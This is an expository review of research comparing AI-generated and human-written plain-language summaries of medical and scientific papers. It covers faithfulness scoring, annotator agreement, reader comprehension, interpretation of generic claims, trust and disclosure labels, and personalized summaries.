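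One abstract in the collection reports that pregabalin, a drug for epilepsy and some kinds of chronic pain, had mild negative effects on thinking in healthy volunteers. It describes these effects as "one factor to be considered" when doctors choose and monitor long-term treatment. Mistral's lay version describes the information as "essential" for that purpose. Gemini's conclusion drops the word "mild". GPT-4o's version states that antiepileptic drugs treat seizures and chronic pain, although the abstract said this only of pregabalin. The researchers nevertheless praise GPT-4o's version for preserving the original meaning. A reviewer concentrating on the findings could easily miss the broader claim because it appears in an introductory sentence.

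### Model summaries against human ones

Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, report faithfulness scores that appear to strongly favor models over human writers. Ten models' scientific summaries of prostate cancer papers scored 88.9 percent, while plain language summaries by people scored 61.6 percent.

A panel of five language models produced these scores. The models split each summary into separate statements, 19,646 in all, and judged whether the paper's title and abstract supported each one. All five had also written some of the summaries, so they were partly judging their own work. Human experts checked a sample of 631 statements.

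The two sets of summaries also described different papers. The human-written ones came from a collection of papers in the PLOS journals and *eLife*, filtered for the words "cancer" and "patient". They were plain summaries, which have to explain terms that a scientific summary can repeat from the abstract. Writers of plain summaries can also draw on the whole paper, but the panel accepted only the title and abstract as evidence.

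Suppose a plain summary contains ten statements: six from the abstract, three correct definitions and one accurate result from the body of the paper. It would score 60 percent even though none of them is false. Stenzl and colleagues think added context probably explains the human writers' low score, and they call for a way to tell acceptable additions from unacceptable ones. Until someone separates the two, the 61.6 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often human summaries mislead.

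The researchers could have made a better comparison, because they also had models write plain language summaries of the same prostate cancer abstracts. Scoring those against the models' scientific summaries would have shown how much faithfulness is lost in plain language when the paper and the writer stay the same. Instead, the models' plain summaries appear mainly in the readability results. On a scale where higher means easier, they had a median of 42.3, compared with 28.8 for the human plain summaries. The models' scientific summaries, which had received the 88.9 percent, had a median of 24.1. The article therefore bases its claim of faithfulness on the models' scientific summaries and its claim of readability on their plain ones.

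In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, Rinderknecht, Engelmann and colleagues (2025) took 204 articles from the journal *Cancers*, which requires authors to supply a lay summary, and had ChatGPT-4 write two more for each. One came from a simple prompt and the other from a prompt that also asked for the easiest possible reading. Two clinical experts rated all three versions for accuracy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. Twenty-five of the authors' summaries received a score below 4 from at least one expert, compared with 4 summaries from the simple prompt and 2 from the second prompt. The second prompt made the text much easier to read without lowering its accuracy ratings. But about four in five of the model summaries had the top score, so a small difference in accuracy would have been hard to detect on this scale.

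The authors were at a disadvantage even in this comparison. The journal's instructions ask them to explain why they did the research, what they hoped to achieve and how the findings might affect other researchers. ChatGPT-4 got the same instructions but was also asked for the methods and key findings. The experts then marked summaries down for missing essential information, again judged against the abstract. In the study, 79 percent of the summaries from the second prompt counted as "high-quality", compared with only 5 percent of the authors' summaries, but this result has little to do with accuracy. It also depends on readability and on a length of 120 to 150 words, and 69 percent of the authors' summaries failed on length alone.

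A model also did better than expert writers in *Large language model versus clinician written summaries of research papers* (Guthmann, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 24 short expert-written research appraisals for family doctors with Microsoft Copilot's summaries of the same papers. Two raters using a 13-item checklist found errors in 9 of the expert texts and 2 of the model's. The experts most often fell short on background and limitations. In Peters and Chin-Yee, expert digests broadened claims far less than the models did. Despite the apparent conflict, the two results may both be right, because a text can include every item on a checklist and still state its conclusion too broadly.

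Raters in blind comparisons may also be able to tell which summaries a person wrote. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists tried to pick out the expert-written summary from those of three models. They were right in 32 of 50 attempts, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. Some recognized the models by their mistakes, such as a summary mislabeled as a systematic review. The expert-written summaries scored slightly higher overall.

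### Readability and fidelity together

A text can become easier to read because it says less, so a readability score means little unless someone also checks the content. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Simplification of Open Access Pediatric Strabismus Literature*, measured both readability and content. They gave DeepSeek-V3 the full text of 85 articles on strabismus, or misaligned eyes, in children. They told it to write at most 800 words at a middle-school level, keep all medically significant numbers, and add no outside information.

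One of their two readability measures was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The average grade level fell from 15.79 to 7.84, or from university level to about eighth grade. The formula doesn't measure meaning. If the average word length stays the same, cutting ten words from every sentence lowers the grade by 3.9, whether those words were padding or gave the dose, duration and comparison group. Aiming for a low grade can therefore lead a model to drop qualifiers.

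The model apparently left out little that mattered to specialists in these summaries. Two strabismus specialists compared each summary with its article and rated 81 good, 4 moderate and none poor. "Good" meant that the summary kept all key concepts, data and conclusions without distorting them or adding anything. All four moderate ratings went to summaries of reviews, although there were only 19 of these. Compression may explain this, as the researchers suggest, because the model cut reviews to about a sixth of their length, original studies to less than a quarter and case reports to a little over half. The case report summaries kept all the key content but remained the hardest to read, and on average they exceeded the word limit.

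The experts rated none of the 85 summaries as poor, but the true rate of poor summaries could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. The ratings are also coarse, since each is a single word for a text that averages 724 words.

Jiang's specialists found no seriously flawed summaries, while Williams's annotator found a clear violation in at least 45 percent. Both studies used prompts that banned outside information and scoring schemes that penalized unsupported additions. Their models and sources differed, but they probably also differed in what they counted as an addition. It is hard to explain strabismus surgery to a 13-year-old without a definition or two that the article lacks. An annotator who requires every statement to appear in the record would count those definitions as unsupported, even if specialists accepted them as translation and rated the summary "good".

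### What annotators can and can't establish

Annotation is most useful when it identifies both the type of error and the sentence that contains it. An editor can then correct the sentence, and a researcher can see whether a model tends to omit doses or invent explanations. *Cohen's kappa* and similar statistics measure how much annotators agree beyond chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c).

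| Study | What people checked | Checkers | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 51 summaries | 1 annotator | None possible |
| Stenzl and colleagues | 631 statements | Up to 3 experts each | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Rinderknecht and colleagues | 612 summaries of 204 articles | 2 clinical experts | 0.68 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 85 summaries | 2 specialists | Not calculated |

Kappa is easy to misread. Stenzl and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.40 among their model judges as 40 percent agreement, but kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so the raw agreement could be much higher. If two judges each accept 90 percent of statements, they will agree on 82 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.40 means they agree on about 89 percent. When ratings are very one-sided, kappa can be low even though raters almost always agree. If one strabismus specialist had rated all 85 summaries good and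 the other had rated 81 good and 4 moderate, they would have agreed 95 percent of the time with a kappa of zero. Jiang and colleagues say that near-perfect agreement made kappa impossible to calculate, and they settled the few disagreements by discussion.

Agreement between annotators also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *ReLay* (2026), pairs of medical annotators agreed on 86 to 90 percent of statements. They judged restatements against the abstract and treated explanations as a separate group. By contrast, Vendeville and colleagues found kappas of only 0.19 to 0.44 for fluency errors, which require no scientific knowledge to identify.

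Error rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because some are the share of statements or sentences with errors and others are the share of whole summaries. Williams cites earlier work in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences from medical summaries. If such errors were spread randomly across sentences, about 14 percent of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

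Harm is harder to judge than error. The clinicians in that earlier work classed 44 percent of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect a diagnosis or treatment. For *MedVAL-Bench*, 12 physicians graded the risk of 840 model-written medical texts. Such grades help an editor decide what to fix first, but they are predictions about readers the physicians never observed. They may also be less consistent than judgments about whether a source supports a claim. When *ReLay*'s annotators judged whether a summary tailored to one person reinforced that person's bias, agreement between pairs ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

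Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Rinderknecht and colleagues tested their summaries on patients or families. A specialist may rate the statement that an operation "straightened the eyes in most children" as accurate, already knowing that straight eyes don't guarantee normal depth perception. A parent may take it to mean that the child will see normally, and the specialist's rating wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

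## What readers understand from plain summaries

Finding out whether a parent has misread a summary requires questioning the parent. In the experiments below, researchers gave plain summaries to groups of readers, and everyone in a group got the same text regardless of what they already knew. *Comprehension* is what readers can answer correctly after reading. It differs from how well they say they understood, how sure they feel and how much they trust the text. Few of the experiments measured more than one or two of these four outcomes.

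### Equal ratings, unequal answers

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and answers to questions. They used 50 biomedical abstracts that already had human-written plain language summaries, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. Four of the prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one asked for all four, and one set no particular goal.

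The 150 readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All lived in the United States, and the researchers excluded anyone with medical training or graduate courses in biology. Three quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were better educated than the American public.

Readers didn't know who had written the summary. They answered three multiple-choice questions on the study's motivation, methods and main results, and rated the summary for simplicity and coherence. The summary then disappeared, and they wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they saw the summary again beside the abstract and rated how informative it was, how faithful it was, and whether it added the background they needed.

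The GPT-4 version meant to be simple got the lowest ratings for simplicity, but the only significant difference from the human summaries was that readers found the "informative" version worse at supplying background. However, readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading a human-written summary, even though readability formulas scored all six GPT-4 versions as easier than the human text.

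Readers who rated a summary higher also tended to answer more questions correctly, and perceived faithfulness was the best predictor. But the link was weak. A rating one standard deviation higher went with about 0.05 more on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, or about a seventh of a question on a three-question test. Two summaries can therefore easily get the same ratings and leave their readers knowing different things. The link may also arise because people like a text more once they have understood it.

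Forgetting can't explain the gap, because readers still had the summary in view when they answered. Careless readers probably can't explain it either, because random clicking should affect every version about equally, which would shrink a real difference rather than create one. Some readers did seem careless. The counts in the article imply that readers got about 54 percent of all questions right, while those who called themselves experts on the topic got 24 percent, about what guessing gives with four options. Guo and colleagues suggest these participants were overconfident, but since the study had excluded people with medical training, random clicking seems at least as likely.

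The questions are a bigger worry. Another model, Llama 3, wrote them and people reviewed them, but the article doesn't identify the text Llama 3 worked from. If it was the human summary, the questions would suit that version best. The human writers may also have known more, because GPT-4 had only the abstract, while a person who knows the whole study can explain its purpose. Guo and colleagues say they don't know which features of the human summaries helped.

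The paper also gives conflicting accounts of recall. Its results section reports no significant difference, with slightly higher scores for some GPT-4 versions, but its discussion says recall was significantly better after human summaries. The results section should take precedence, so only the multiple-choice questions show an advantage for human summaries.

### A trial that asked for opinions

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) seems to contradict this. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a medical question, and each has a plain language summary. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o write new summaries from the abstracts of 18 reviews and compared them with the published ones. The study was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether something new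 is worse than the existing option by more than a set margin, here one point on a ten-point scale.

Thirteen people judged the summaries without knowing who had written them. Half of the 144 assessments came from two members of a Cochrane editorial group, who were also co-authors of the study. The other half came from eleven Danish laypeople, recruited through personal networks and social media, who read the summaries in English. All thirteen assessors rated how well each summary informed them, how easy it was to read and whether it had the right amount of detail. The median scores were 9, 10 and 9 for the ChatGPT-4o summaries and 8 on all three for the human ones. The assessors considered 64 percent of the ChatGPT-4o summaries good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36 percent of the human ones.

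The trial did not test whether the assessors understood the summaries. Its outcomes are comparable to the ratings in the study by Guo and colleagues, where the model's summaries also did well. A layperson can give a summary 9 out of 10 for information and still not know what the treatment was compared with. Both studies can therefore be right, because people may like a model's summary as much as a human one, or more, and learn less from it.

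Ágústsdóttir and colleagues also used a newer model and a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance. They revised the prompt after finding invented, missing or altered content in early drafts. The human-written summaries in their study may have been easier to beat, since earlier research had found that Cochrane's summaries were hard to read and did not follow the guidance consistently.

The two editors also scored each summary on a ten-item checklist. The standard for describing the limitations of the evidence was met in 64 percent of assessments of the ChatGPT-4o summaries and 36 percent of assessments of the human-written ones. The checklist came from the same guidance as the prompt, which favors the model, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the human authors had followed that guidance. Even so, the ChatGPT-4o summaries fell short in about a third of assessments, although the template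 for this type of summary includes a section on limitations.

### When experts correct the draft

Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) tested readers' comprehension in a larger trial, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. They randomly assigned adults to read either three summaries produced with ChatGPT or the three published summaries of the same reviews. Among the 453 people analyzed, comprehension averaged 88.9 percent for the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0 percent for the human ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from about −2 to +2 percentage points, well within the trial's margin of 10 points.

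People checked and revised the model's drafts before participants read them. In the protocol that Devane and colleagues published in 2025, two experts check the draft against a quality list and send it back for up to three rounds of revision. An expert then finishes the text, and a member of the public reviews it. The checks found numerical errors, which the team corrected. The result therefore applies to a model working with several careful people, and it can't show how well readers would have understood the first draft.

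Scores near 90 percent also leave little room for one text to do better than another. If most questions are easy, both groups will score high. The trial used only three reviews, chosen for relevance to common health concerns, and participants had to rate their own English reading at least 7 out of 10.

*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared GPT-4's summaries with the significance statements in *PNAS*, short paragraphs in which scientists explain to a broad scientific readership why their paper matters. Participants read one version from each of five pairs, answered a multiple-choice question about its overall meaning, and then summarized it in their own words. They understood the GPT-4 summaries better, according to Neuroscience News. This doesn't have to conflict with the result from Guo and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did worse than people who had set out to write for the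 public. Significance statements tend to be more technical than plain language summaries for patients, and a question about the overall meaning is easier than separate questions about motive, method and result.

These findings do not support a general ranking of people and models. The models tested are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and even the ChatGPT version in the 2025 Cochrane trial has several successors.

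### One sentence, several meanings

A summary can also mislead readers who understand every word, if they read more into its sentences than the scientist who approved them did. Peters and colleagues measured this difference in their experiment on generics. They wrote each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three forms: as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge. Every participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each form. Participants used five-point scales to rate how broadly each conclusion applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was.

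The participants were 192 laypeople, defined as having at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the questions in 50 separate runs each. The table shows how many points each group's ratings were above or below laypeople's on the five-point scale. Each value in the past-tense column is the sum of two coefficients in the paper.

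| Group | Breadth, generic | Breadth, past tense | Credibility, generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.81 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.72 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.69 |

Readers can disagree about what a generic sentence such as "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" means because it doesn't specify whether some, many or all people benefit. A researcher in the field knows that such a sentence is usually based on one group of patients studied for a limited time, and that a group can benefit on average even if some people in it don't. A lay reader who doesn't know this may take the sentence to mean that people like them will benefit.

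Peters and colleagues consider two explanations for the experts' narrower reading of generics. Experts might share so much background that they mentally add "in this study" to every generic. If so, they should rate generics and carefully qualified sentences as about equally broad. Or they might notice that generics are broad and distrust them, and so rate the two kinds of sentence very differently. The results fit distrust better, since psychologists' breadth ratings fell more than laypeople's when the wording changed from generic to past tense or to a hedge. Scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople in how they rated generics, which Peters and colleagues take as a sign that the caution comes from knowing the field. But there were only 20 of these scientists, and their ratings also fell more than laypeople's when the wording changed to the past tense.

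Editors of summaries are often advised to change "reduce" to "reduced", and Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 comparison of summaries with papers counted past-tense results as suitably narrow. Yet laypeople and experts differed more in how they read past-tense sentences than in how they read generics. Experts took the past tense as a strong signal that the finding concerned the people studied, while laypeople took it as a weaker one. Describing the participants, as in "the patients were adults with heart disease", is probably a better way to keep lay readers from overgeneralizing than changing the tense, though the experiment didn't test added details.

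Summaries can be cautious about scope without losing credibility. Across all groups, past-tense conclusions were slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points), while hedged conclusions were less credible than generics (by 0.14). The hedged conclusions included both "might", which was unpopular, and "the study suggests".

The models' ratings need careful interpretation because fifty runs of ChatGPT-5 are repeated samples from one system at one time, not responses from fifty people. Their pattern is still relevant to summaries because it fits the frequent generics in model output. When asked for the best way to report a moderate effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of 50 runs, compared with 6 percent of the people who made a choice. One answer included the objection that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts.

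The breadth ratings are ambiguous because someone who answers "all people" may believe the finding holds for everyone, or may only be reporting the sentence's literal meaning. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their question doesn't separate the two. They also showed the sentences without context. Because 93 percent of their laypeople had a bachelor's degree, the experiment provides little evidence about readers with less schooling.

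### Easy texts and confident readers

Psychologists were studying the side effects of plain writing before language models could produce it. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues had laypeople read articles about science, some written for the public and some for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and felt more confident in their own judgment of them. The researchers call this the *easiness effect*. They worry that readers who follow a text easily may forget how much they depend on experts to judge whether its claims are sound.

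Some of that extra confidence may be deserved, because people can't judge a claim they don't understand. But readers can understand an explanation without being able to evaluate the evidence. The popular account of the invented Sift paper would be easy to follow, and a reader could finish it convinced that companies should adopt Sift, without knowing that one training run is weak evidence for that conclusion.

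Readers of these articles compared easy texts with difficult ones, all written by people, so applying the result to AI summaries is an inference. It is a worrying one because Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4 summaries scored as easier to read than human summaries but led to fewer correct answers. If easy wording raises confidence regardless of who writes it, such summaries could leave readers more confident but less well informed. Guo and colleagues didn't ask how sure readers were of each answer. Adding that question after each multiple-choice item would show whether readers were confident in their wrong answers.

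### Trust in labels and in texts

Readers can trust a text without understanding it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers' trust in an abstract depends on who wrote it. The study used machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release, with three versions of each abstract: the authors' original, one that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and the same model's rewrite of the original. The 69 readers all had some training in statistics or computer science, and most had or were working towards a doctorate. About half were told which version they were reading, and the rest had to guess.

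Those who guessed how the abstracts were written did no better than chance, with 35 right out of 98. They took 20 of the 33 fully generated abstracts for purely human work and identified only 3 correctly. Cochrane's lay readers did no better in the trial by Devane and colleagues. They attributed 56 percent of the AI-assisted summaries and 55 percent of the human-written ones to AI with human review.

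Akpinar and colleagues conclude that readers prefer abstracts that a person wrote and a model edited, but this preference came from readers who knew the labels. When readers saw all three versions together, they chose the edited one 45 percent of the time and each of the other two 27 to 28 percent of the time. Readers who knew the labels chose the edited version 55 percent of the time. Among those who didn't, the three versions did not differ significantly. Readers seem to have liked the idea of a person and a model working together at least as much as they liked the text.

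The paper also argues that disclosure itself builds trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust was:

| Version | Readers not told | Readers told |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Average trust in fully generated abstracts was only 0.03 points higher when readers knew that AI had written them, which is no evidence that telling readers made a difference. Akpinar and colleagues nevertheless say that disclosure increased trust in these abstracts, because trust was significantly above zero only when readers knew. The increases for the other two versions are larger and suggest that a label mentioning a human author reassures people. By contrast, Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in the people and organizations that had used it.

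Labels may also have changed what readers paid attention to. In their comments, readers who had to guess who wrote a summary looked for signs of a machine, such as odd phrasing or a missing result, and were often wrong about them. Readers who saw a label wrote more about missing numbers and comparisons. A language model did much of the coding of these comments, so this result is tentative and needs follow-up. If it holds, labels could help readers focus on the evidence.

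The experiment doesn't show whether this trust was deserved. The researchers did not check the generated abstracts against the papers, and the readers couldn't because they didn't have the papers. The readers were also not laypeople. For the public, the best evidence is the Cochrane trial, where trust averaged 3.98 out of 5 for the AI-assisted summaries and 3.91 for the human ones. Experts had already corrected the AI-assisted summaries, so similar trust was reasonable. Readers who can't tell the two kinds of text apart would presumably trust an uncorrected draft, including its wrong numbers, about as much.

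### Memory for caveats

A caveat only helps a reader who still has it in mind when making a decision. None of these experiments measured that.

The Cochrane trial came closest to testing whether readers understand the limits of the evidence. According to the protocol, two of its ten questions for each summary concern the main limitations and the certainty of the evidence. Participants answered them right after reading. The overall average was 89 percent, or about 1.1 wrong answers out of ten, so readers could have got anywhere from 45 to 100 percent of those two questions right, depending on how many of the errors fell on them. Separate scores for the two questions would show where in that range readers fell.

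Guo and colleagues tested memory minutes after reading, but they scored it by counting the words that a reader's account shared with the summary. If a summary says "The drug reduced pain in a small trial of adults" and a reader writes "The drug reduced pain," the reader loses credit for six missing words, just as they would for leaving out six words of background. The score therefore can't show whether readers forgot the limitations in particular. The study's multiple-choice questions covered motivation, methods and main results, but not limitations.

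In a better test, researchers could give people a summary with its caveats intact, wait a week, and ask whom the study included, what the treatment was compared with and how sure the researchers were. A second group could answer the same questions immediately, to help show which caveats readers missed and which they forgot. Caveats that readers miss may need a better place in the summary, while those they forget may need repeating when they make the decision, for example in a conversation with their doctor.

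## Experiments with summaries matched to the reader

One reader may need a caveat explained that another already knows, and a model can easily write a different version for each. Some researchers match a summary to a type of reader, such as someone who has never heard of the topic. Others *personalize* it by giving the model details about one individual, such as their education, interests or earlier questions. Either approach is useful only if readers do better with the matched summary than with a standard one, and if the summary stays accurate.

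### Three levels of difficulty

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports the first close test of matching summaries to readers by level. The researchers picked ten papers that had done well on r/science, a Reddit forum, on subjects from public policy to nanotechnology, and prepared a summary of each at three levels. The high level consisted of sentences that a science writer selected from the paper. The medium level was for adults with a college education, and the low level was for high school students. Every summary had five sections, covering the paper's aim, methods, findings, limitations and real-world impact. All five started closed, so the researchers could record which ones a reader opened.

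Each of the three studies recruited about 200 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each participant read summaries of three different papers, one at each level, and rated them from 1 to 5 for ease, interest, value and how confident they felt that they had understood them. They also rated their familiarity with the topic, from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (has written research papers on it). The science writer wrote the low and medium versions for the first study. GPT-3 wrote them for the second and was free to leave things out. GPT-3.5 wrote them for the third, with instructions to explain details instead of removing them.

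In the first study, people new to a topic rated the low version 1.49 points easier than the high one and were 1.16 points more confident that they understood it. For people who rated their familiarity 4, the differences were 0.61 and 0.13 points, and neither was significant. August and colleagues conclude that knowledgeable readers have a similar experience with all three versions. The first study is weak evidence for this. Only 26 of its 597 familiarity ratings were a 4 and none was a 5, so the 0.61-point difference in ease could well be real.

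The second study had far more of these readers, with 219 of 573 ratings at 4 or 5, and for them the ease of the low and high versions differed by less than 0.1 points. But some of these people may not have been what they said they were. The researchers had dropped the requirement that participants hold Mechanical Turk's "master" status, and they excluded 12 people who admitted cheating or technical trouble, compared with one in the first study. Participants claimed to have written research papers on the topic in nearly one rating in ten, compared with none in the first study and under 1 percent in the third. Careless participants would also tend to rate every version about the same.

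In the first two studies, knowledgeable readers skipped more sections of the easy versions. Readers with a familiarity of 4 in the first study skipped 0.68 more of the five sections in the low version than in the high one. In the second study, the gap was 0.90 sections for those who chose 5. This bears on accuracy because readers skipped the limitations more often than any other section, and someone who never opens them has in effect read a summary without caveats. The difference was modest, since limitations made up 25 percent of all skipped sections, compared with 20 percent under an even spread. In the third study, no familiarity group skipped significantly more of the low version than of the high one, although the paper's discussion claims the pattern for all three studies. Moderately familiar readers in that study skipped most in the medium version.

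None of the three studies included a comprehension question. The paper's "understanding" ratings measure readers' own confidence, so the 1.16-point gain among newcomers may reflect better comprehension or only the easiness effect.

### Simpler words or less information

A text for beginners can be easier because it uses simpler words or because it contains less information. August and colleagues marked each piece of information in the high versions, which averaged 483 words, and counted how many the other versions kept. The table compares the low versions from the three studies. The last two columns show how many points higher newcomers rated the low versions than the high ones.

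| Writer of the low version | Average words | Information kept | Ease | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 359 | 48% | +1.49 | +1.16 |
| GPT-3, free to omit | 259 | 42% | +1.65 | +1.10 |
| GPT-3.5, told to explain everything | 1,005 | 98% | +0.36 | +0.42 |

Newcomers' gain in ease was more than three quarters smaller in the third study, where the model had to keep the content, than in the second. Simpler words alone should have produced about the same gain in both studies, so the earlier versions were apparently easy in large part because they left things out.

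The second and third studies differed in more than content, so the contrast between them isn't clean. The third study's low version was almost four times as long as the second's, so readers may have tired of it. Its wording was also less simple, with 37 percent of its words outside the thousand most common in English, compared with 28 percent. The model and the recruitment rules differed too. The comparison within the third study is better controlled. The low version had nearly the same content as the high one in plainer words, and newcomers found it slightly easier even though it was twice as long. So did people with a familiarity of 2, by 0.67 points, although the paper's text limits the benefit to complete beginners. The reverse case, a technically worded summary cut to 42 percent of its content, is still untested. If readers found it almost as easy as GPT-3's version, simple words would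 matter less than most guidance on plain language implies.

Leaving information out does not necessarily distort a paper. The low versions most often dropped details of the findings, and the science writer reported keeping only the most important result. This is normal in a summary unless a dropped result qualifies the one that was kept. The five fixed headings also provided a place for limitations at every level, and a model writing free text might leave them out.

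GPT-3 wrote 120 titles and sections for the second study, and 14 contained false information. Five of these reversed a finding. For example, one paper had found that time spent on video games did not lead to aggression, and GPT-3 wrote that it could. One of the researchers replaced all 14 before any participant saw them, so participants rated text that a person had checked.

The researchers found no factual errors in GPT-3.5's text for the third study, but one of their printed examples is doubtful. The original sentence describes using "nanorgs", living cells combined with nanoscale materials, as sugar-free factories for fuels and chemicals. The low version describes a chance to create the tiny organisms themselves, rather than fuels and chemicals, without sugar. Someone counting the information kept could easily miss this change, since "nanorgs" and "without sugar" are both still there.

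### A conversation before the summary

*ReLay* did test comprehension, and it matched summaries to individuals instead of levels. Its 50 readers were Americans without medical training, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. More than half had at most a high school diploma, which makes them more like the general public than the readers in most of the experiments so far. They were probably also unusually patient, since only 50 of the 128 people who qualified finished every stage.

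Each person read six summaries of Cochrane reviews, for a total of 300 reader-summary pairs. The first three were Cochrane's plain language summaries. For the other three, the reader asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the abstract. A model then used the abstract and the conversation to write a summary for that reader.

After each summary, the readers answered four multiple-choice questions about the review's motivation and results. Each question had three options, any number of which could be correct. Out of 12 possible points for three summaries, the readers averaged 9.03 (75 percent) with the expert-written text and 9.83 (82 percent) with the personalized text. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 0.21 to 1.39 points. Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the personalized text, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. Medical annotators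 had chosen the questions and left out methodological details, so the score is a poor measure of whether readers understood the limits of the evidence.

The readers also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The largest gain, 0.45 points, was for explaining unfamiliar concepts. But the ratings were almost unrelated to comprehension, with no correlation stronger than 0.08. Fifty readers are too few to rule out a weak link like the one Guo and colleagues found.

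The researchers also found that education, health literacy, age, sex and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would gain from the personalized text. With a sample of 50, though, they could have detected only a large difference between kinds of reader. August and colleagues had found that familiarity mattered a great deal, but they measured how the reading felt.

### The test questions in the prompt

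The two halves of the experiment differed in more than personalization. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so they had practice by the time they read the personalized ones. The researchers argue that slow learning doesn't explain the higher scores, because scores did not climb steadily within either half and rose sharply at the switch. That is a reasonable argument, but other things changed at the switch too. The personalized summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398. Before reading each one, people had also exchanged about seven turns with a chatbot about the same abstract. Someone who has just asked what a treatment does will probably do better on a question about it, whatever the summary contains.

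A more serious problem appears only in the appendix, which prints the prompt for the personalized summaries. Along with the abstract and the conversation, the prompt contains the comprehension questions that the reader was about to answer. It requires the summary to include information from which a careful reader can "logically deduce every correct answer", and it forbids statements that would justify the wrong options. It also forbids labeling or listing the answers. *ReLay* lists personalization, interactivity, generation method, length and writing style as differences between the two conditions, but it doesn't list the model's access to the questions.

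The expert-written text also had an advantage, because GPT-4o drafted the questions from the Cochrane summary and was instructed to make them answerable from that summary alone. In principle, then, both texts contained the answers. But the Cochrane writers had many things to tell a general reader and didn't know which four someone would ask about. The model had the questions, so it could give each of those points a sentence and drop whatever might lead a reader to a wrong option. Rewriting a text this way should raise scores for any group of readers, even one whose members have nothing in common.

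The rise from 9.03 to 9.83 therefore can't be credited to personalization. People scored somewhat higher after a conversation and a summary from a model that had the test questions in its prompt. Some of the gain may well come from fitting the text to the reader, but the experiment can't show how much. The obvious control is to remove the test questions from the prompt and give half the readers a summary written from somebody else's conversation. Both groups would then have chatted with the model and read a summary of the same length, so any remaining difference in scores would come from matching the summary to the reader.

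The conversations could also do harm. Five readers scored more than one point lower in the personalized half. This may be partly chance, because they had started from an unusually high average of 11 out of 12, but the researchers found a plausible cause in several of their transcripts. One reader asked about programs to improve diet and exercise in childcare centers. The review had found that these programs had little or no effect, but the chatbot described what they often include, and the reader then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another asked only for definitions of rating scales and types of antidepressant, and missed several questions about outcomes and side effects. The chatbot told a third, without saying anything strictly false, that doctors recommend a cough medicine for children over two. When the test asked which age group raised safety concerns, the reader picked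 the older children instead of those under two.

### The cost in accuracy

To measure accuracy, the *ReLay* researchers had five models write further summaries, some with no information about the reader and some with a profile based on the reader's survey answers. The profile was either a structured list of attributes or a short first-person life story that GPT-5.2 had written from the same answers. In other conditions, the researchers also gave the model abstracts that the same reader or a similar one had seen before, along with the questions that reader had asked or the terms they had found hard.

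GPT-4o mini split each summary into separate claims and sorted them into restatements of the abstract and added explanations. GPT-5.2 then checked the restatements against the abstract to give a faithfulness score, and the added explanations against five excerpts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to give a factuality score. Each claim received 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none. The table shows the results for the summaries written by GPT-5.2. Its two middle columns show how well the summaries met the needs readers had expressed.

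| Information about the reader | Requested explanations given | Readers' questions covered | Faithfulness | Factuality of added explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Structured profile | 0.554 | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Life story | 0.525 | 0.557 | 0.923 | 0.488 |
| Profile plus one similar reader | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.947 | 0.533 |

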